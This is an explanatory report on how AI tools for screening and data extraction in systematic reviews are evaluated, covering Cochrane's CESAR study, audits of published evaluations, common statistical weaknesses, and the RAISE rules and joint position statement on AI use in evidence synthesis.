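Cochrane's CESAR study compares people alone, people with an AI tool, and the tool alone in screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data for updates of Cochrane reviews. It is designed to show what the human check adds. In the human-only control, two trained researchers complete each step independently.

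The design comes from adaptive platform trials, which researchers used to test several COVID-19 treatments at once. All the tools share the same human control, so each one doesn't need its own. At interim analyses, the researchers can drop a tool that does badly and add another without starting again. In *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner, who leads CESAR, puts the number of review updates at roughly 15 and describes CESAR as the first study to measure how errors affect a review's findings and conclusions. Tools with the same error rate can distort these to very different degrees. The researchers will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see how much the answers vary.

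Gartlehner presented the slides *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* on 27 April 2026, in a webinar in the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care* (2026) series. The researchers will drop a tool if either its estimated score or the most favourable end of the confidence interval misses a limit.

| Measure | Drop if the estimate is | Drop if even the most favourable value is |
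|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | below 50% | below 60% |
| Recall in data extraction | below 90% | below 98% |
| Items with a major error | above 3% | above 2.5% |

The recall limits come from a survey of what people who work with reviews expect of AI. Three quarters of them would want a tool to exceed the lower limit, and the upper limit would satisfy three quarters of them. The limits for major errors come from the Claude study.

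These expectations are higher than people achieve. In the Claude study, recall in extraction was 89.4% with Claude and 86.5% for people alone, so both would fail these rules if recall were measured the same way. The volunteers who screened alone in the 2020 trial would also fail, because even the upper end of their confidence interval (91.2%) is below 95%. CESAR could therefore drop a tool that does as well as its human control, though the shared control would show this.

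Each result will also rest on few data. The slides describe a planned exploratory analysis of 10 to 15 updates, with tools assigned by block randomisation to keep the numbers per tool balanced. An update may add only a few new studies. If it adds five and a tool misses one, the tool's recall for that update is 80%.

Cochrane chose the tools from 48 proposals. Its staff first narrowed these to 18 tools that were already available, affordable and evaluated in some way, and that covered screening or data extraction. They then scored the 18, giving double weight to alignment with the RAISE recommendations and to the quality of earlier evaluations. Seven volunteers from Cochrane's joint AI methods group received the nine highest-scoring tools, but two tools were dropped because they had no public evaluation studies. The volunteers independently ranked the remaining seven, and the top two, Laser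 AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study. The other five are in reserve.

Cochrane relied on developers' information and did not try the tools itself, so its ranking doesn't show which are most accurate. Cochrane excluded systems that complete several tasks without human oversight, and gave lower priority to tools that depend on users writing good prompts. It had hoped to favour open-source tools, but only one reached the final seven, and that one couldn't extract data.

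Gartlehner discloses in the slides that RTI International bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and reports no personal ties to either company. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, fund the study. Cochrane pays the developers a small contribution for taking part under contract and states that choosing the two tools is not an endorsement.

Two teams of Cochrane authors were the first to train on the tools and pilot the protocol in 2026. Cochrane expected interim analyses mid-year and results towards the end of the year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner also works, lists the project as running from 5 March to 30 November 2026. Tahmasebi and colleagues from the CESAR team explained the study in a blog post on 14 October. The team did not appear to have published any interim or final results by early December.

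## How sound the evaluations are, and the rules for using the tools

Until CESAR's results are available, review teams choosing a tool have to rely on published evaluations. There are more than 200, and most report that the tools work well. Three groups of researchers have audited these evaluations, and all found gaps that make the results hard to check or apply.

### Three audits

In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues searched nine databases up to 1 December 2025 for studies that tested a language model on a review task against a reference standard. They found 229 studies with 440 separate tests. They scored from 0 to 1 how fully the studies reported their methods, and judged the risk of bias with an adapted version of QUADAS-2.

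The average reporting score was 0.52, but scores were much lower for the details readers most need. Protocol information scored 0.12. Without a protocol, readers can't tell whether the researchers changed the scoring rules after seeing the results. Model details scored 0.30, and nobody can repeat a test without knowing which version of the model it used.

Researchers reported locking the test set in only one of the 440 tests. Locking means setting aside the papers used for scoring before anyone starts to improve the prompts. Some researchers may have done this without mentioning it. Lai and colleagues still rated 60.6% of their risk-of-bias assessments as low risk. This is possible because QUADAS-2 covers several parts of a study, so a test can have a sound reference standard even if its development and test data were badly separated.

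Lai and colleagues counted 837 claims that researchers made about their results, and two thirds were cautiously worded. For 47.5% of the tests, researchers claimed that the model was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications. Even when the wording is cautious, the reported accuracy may be too high.

Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, also covered older software. They found 222 articles from January 2021 to early 2025 that evaluated 65 named tools. Most of the articles dealt with screening titles and abstracts (61.7%) or extracting data (26.1%). Only one article was a randomised trial.

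Nine articles (4.1%) measured the effect on workload. They used work saved over sampling, which is the share of records that reviewers can leave unread and still find all or most of the relevant studies. Because this score counts records, it leaves out the time people spend writing prompts and checking output. None of the articles compared older screening programs with language models. Sung and colleagues have since ranked the same abstracts with GPT-5 and ASReview, but such comparisons are still rare. Without them, a team can't tell whether a language model improves on software it already has.

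The third audit, *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), is a living review, updated as new papers appear. It included 117 publications up to August 2024, 17 of them on large language models. Before language models, developers trained a program on one set of labelled texts and tested it on another. All 53 papers in the review's first edition gave some indication of how they had obtained the two sets. A language model needs no such training, and many of the newer papers don't explain which texts the researchers used to write their prompts, or whether they counted those texts in the final score. Of 13 papers that prompted a model without giving it examples, seven gave too little information about the prompts and settings.

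The share of papers that report the raw counts of true and false positives and negatives fell from 24% in the first edition to 15% in the latest. The latest edition includes the first 53 papers, so only about 5 of the 64 newer ones (8%) can have reported the counts. But the share of papers with public code rose from 15% to 42%, so readers can recalculate some results themselves. Papers that relied on prompts alone shared their code and data less often.

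### Four weaknesses and how to spot them

Many tools have only been tested by the people who made them, as with otto-SR and some evaluations of Elicit. Developers can get a flattering result without cheating, because they tend to stop adjusting a tool when its score looks good. Readers can compare the researchers' affiliations with the tool's owner, and check who chose the test reviews and who settled disagreements with the reference. Declarations of interest are not enough, because about half of the more recent papers in the first edition of the living review had none. A developer's own test is more convincing if an independent group made the reference and the code is public.

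Small samples are easy to overlook when a tool screens thousands of records, because the precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of eligible studies. If a tool screens 5,000 records and finds all 20 eligible studies, its measured recall is 100%, but its true recall could be as low as 86%. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is above 95% requires at least 59 eligible studies, even if the tool finds all of them.

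In data extraction, the number of articles matters more than the number of items, because items from one article tend to be right or wrong together. Kohli's formula for correlated votes applies here too. The orthopaedic test by Vivekanantha and colleagues had 384 items, 48 from each of eight studies. If we assume that errors within a study had a correlation of 0.1, the 384 items would give about as much information as 67 independent ones. The margin of error around the 85% accuracy would then be about 8.5 percentage points instead of 3.6. Schmidt and colleagues point out that language models have made test sets smaller, because people have to mark the free-text answers.

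A single run can be misleading. In the sepsis test by Oami and colleagues, the answers changed between runs. A paper should state the number of runs and how much the scores varied. If it gives only one score per tool, readers should not make much of a gap of two or three points between tools. Gumus reports pass³, the share of questions on which an agent passes in all three of its runs. An agent with a 90% chance of passing on each run would pass all three on only about 73% of questions.

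The fourth weakness is tuning prompts on the test data. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 50 eligible studies, and each prompt has a true recall of 90%. If the prompts miss studies independently, the best one will score about 97% on average by luck, but its recall on new studies will go back to 90%. Real prompts tend to miss the same studies, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it always makes the tool look better than it is.

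Readers should look for a statement that the researchers wrote the prompts using one set of papers and scored them on another. Scheepens and colleagues did this in 2024, using 100 pest abstracts to write the prompts and another 100 to score them. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate the principle with two imaginary medical students. One scored 95% on the final exam after seeing a leaked copy, and the other scored 68% without one. The second score is a better measure of what the student knows. A model's score is likewise less informative when there is leakage, meaning the model itself has already seen the answer.

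### How old the tested models are

Researchers take months to mark answers and publish a paper in a journal, and companies replace their models in the meantime. The table gives the newest model listed for each of the main tests in medicine and ecology.

| Test | Main models | Newest released | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheepens and colleagues, pest abstracts | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 45 months |
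| Iyer and colleagues, conservation exam | GPT-4o (best score) | May 2024 | 31 months |
| Gartlehner and colleagues, six live reviews | Claude 2.1, 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 months |
| Cao and colleagues, otto-SR | o3-mini, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 months |
| Polzak and colleagues, Cochrane conclusions | DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 months |
| Wyckhuys and colleagues, fall armyworm | ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | August 2025 | 16 months |
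| Jung and colleagues, main test | o3-deep-research, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Sulaimanov and colleagues, brain imaging | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12 months |

The largest comparison inside live reviews used models that are now two and a half years old, while researchers were testing GPT-6 models in autumn 2026. Most published accuracy figures are probably too low for current models, though the gap depends on the task. Rogic and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 at labelling gene-expression experiments. When Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models in September 2026, only GPT-6.1 Sol clearly stood out.

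The lag also affects tools that reviewers have already checked. A company can change the model inside a product without changing the product's name, so the earlier validation applies to a model the product no longer uses. Reviewers need the model version and the test date to know whether a result still applies.

*ReviewPilot* (October 2026) is one of the few evaluations that cover models from late 2026. Its developers tested the system with GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on reviews by an epidemiology group at Imperial College London. The screening test had 5,614 records on Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika, of which the experts had included 854. The extraction test covered five fields, such as the routes of transmission, in 178 papers on models of how diseases spread. ReviewPilot reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.776 in screening and an F1 of up to 0.788 in extraction, and beat both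 a single prompt and AgentSLR, an earlier system.

An independent group produced the reference, which is a strength. But the developers disclose that they ran each method once and refined the screening procedure using scores from the same records, so three of the four weaknesses apply. The macro-F1 is also hard to interpret. A score of 0.776 could come from a tool that found 90% of the relevant records and rejected 84% of the others, which a review team could use, or from one that found 60% and rejected 94%, which it could not.

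ReviewPilot also marks an extracted value as "verified" when software finds the quoted passage in the article. The developers explain that this shows only that the passage exists, not that it supports the value. Reviewers should still read the passage.

Gumus also tested newer models, but chose open ones that run on a laptop so that a hospital could repeat the evaluation without sending patient data elsewhere. No published trial yet appears to have tested a late-2026 model in a live review alongside a human-only control.

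### RAISE and the joint position statement

Organisations that produce reviews have responded with rules for people, since they can't keep testing every new model. The most detailed are the RAISE recommendations. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, trace them to a group from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which reviews social policy) and an international network on automating reviews. The group surveyed 164 people, published a first version in September 2024 and later expanded it into three papers, which cover the duties of each role, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them. According to Cochrane (2026), the fourth version appeared in March 2026.

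In November 2025, Cochrane, Campbell, the health care organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence adopted a common position based on RAISE. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes a review's authors responsible for its content, including the decision to use AI and any errors that result. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and a person must oversee it.

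Authors must disclose any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This includes decisions on eligibility, data extraction, risk of bias, GRADE ratings and drafts of the conclusions, but generally not corrections to spelling or grammar. They should report:

- the name and version of the tool, and the date they used it;
- what they used it for, and at which steps;
- why it is suitable for this review, with evidence from evaluations or a pilot;
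- any financial or other interest they have in it, and who funds it;
- its limitations, and how these might affect the review.

The protocol should already contain this plan, and authors should share prompts, outputs and code where they can. Cochrane has since added a subheading for AI use to all its reviews.

Developers should publish a clear description of how the tool works, its terms of use, full reports of its evaluations, and its strengths, limitations and likely biases. They should include the topics and sources of their training and testing data. Flemyng and colleagues advise authors to consider any independent evaluations as well. RAISE also covers people who write their own prompts. Cochrane's session *Building and evaluating AI tools*, held in November 2026, was aimed at review teams as well as software companies.

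To apply these rules, a team considers the tool's purpose, the source of its training and test data, its validated performance, whether the team can use it properly, and its terms and documentation. The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with extra safeguards, or not proceed. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's reasons for not proceeding include performance claims that rest only on the developer's own tests and terms that let the company train on uploaded material with no way to opt out.

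They also distinguish between validation and verification. For screening, data extraction and quality assessment, a team has to validate the tool within its own review by testing whether it performs well enough on that topic. For drafting text or translating a search from one database to another, a person only needs to check the output.

RAISE does not set a minimum recall or accuracy, because researchers have not agreed on one. Validating a tool can also take more work than the tool saves. If 5% of a review's records are eligible, a team needs to label about 1,200 records by hand to find the 59 eligible ones needed to show a recall above 95%. If 1% are eligible, it needs to label about 5,900. In a small review, the team would finish screening every record by hand before it had labelled that many. Flemyng and colleagues allow a team to rely instead on a justified use of the tool in a similar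 review. This is practical, but several reviews could then rely on the same weak validation.

Nine of the 13 people who wrote the position statement also helped to write RAISE, as they disclose, so the statement is not an independent endorsement. It applies to authors who publish with the four organisations and is voluntary for everyone else. It could become more influential in the United States, where a committee is updating the country's standards for systematic reviews. In April 2026 Thomas and Hair recommended the same expectations to that committee at a National Academies session, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026).

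### Ecology and agriculture

Ecologists formally have the same rules, because the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence signed the position statement and published it in its journal. Practical guidance for the field is less developed. Grainger and Singsaas wrote *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses* for colleagues at the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research, and it is still an early draft (version 0.2). Grainger also helped write the position statement.

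Grainger and Singsaas consider medicine far ahead of ecology in standardised reporting, and note that developers design many of the tools for medical use. They trust the tools most for ranking abstracts. They describe full-text screening as underdeveloped for ecological studies, and say that reviewers still usually extract data by hand. A tool trained on medical trials may misread a field study, and AI searches may favour well-published research in English over the agency and charity reports that ecological reviews often depend on. Grainger and Singsaas therefore recommend that people watch for types of study that the tool keeps excluding, and continue to double-check key decisions.

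Agriculture appears to have no equivalent. A review on crop protection comes under the joint statement if its authors publish it with one of the four organisations, and otherwise under whatever policy the journal has. Agricultural researchers could adopt RAISE as it stands because it is not limited to medicine, but most of the published evaluations they would need to justify using a tool come from medicine.

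### Assigning tasks by measured performance

If no published evaluation fits, a team can run its own, for example with the Knowledge Synthesis Review framework, which Shafqat and colleagues published in August 2026. The team splits the review into four tasks, tests several systems on a sample labelled by experts, and gives each task to the system that did best at it. Experts continue to check the output. Li and colleagues instead propose three tiers of automation, based on the type of data and the harm an error could do.

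Shafqat and colleagues tried the framework on 1,893 documents about AI and work, mostly news and commentary. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on 244 of them.

| Task | Strongest system | Where the systems did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Claude Sonnet 4 on accuracy (82.8%), GPT-5 on recall (91.8%) | Rejecting irrelevant documents |
| Extraction | Claude Sonnet 4 overall | Authors and references, with up to 40% incomplete or wrong |
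| Analysis of single documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Limitations and future directions |
| Synthesis across documents | GPT-5 and NotebookLM | Cultural differences and workers' well-being |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on accuracy and GPT-5 on recall, which is usually what a systematic review needs from screening. Accuracy is also a poor guide here because the experts kept about three quarters of the 244 documents. Accepting all of them would have scored roughly 75%, slightly more than Gemini (74.2%) or NotebookLM (73.8%). GPT-5's high recall came with wrongly included documents. The paper says that GPT-5 accepted every policy brief the experts had excluded, but it also gives GPT-5's specificity on policy briefs as 53.3%, and these two results contradict each other.

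Choosing the best of four systems and reporting its score on the same sample inflates that score slightly, for the same reason that tuning prompts does. A team that follows the framework should test the chosen system again on new records. Shafqat and colleagues then ran the combined workflow on all 1,893 documents, but most had no expert labels, so the run doesn't show whether using several systems is more accurate than using one good one.

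The scores don't apply to the life sciences, where the documents are mostly research articles and the important fields are numerical, but a team there can use the same procedure and repeat it when a new model comes out. The team would need to label a new sample for each topic, with enough eligible records for differences in recall to be meaningful.
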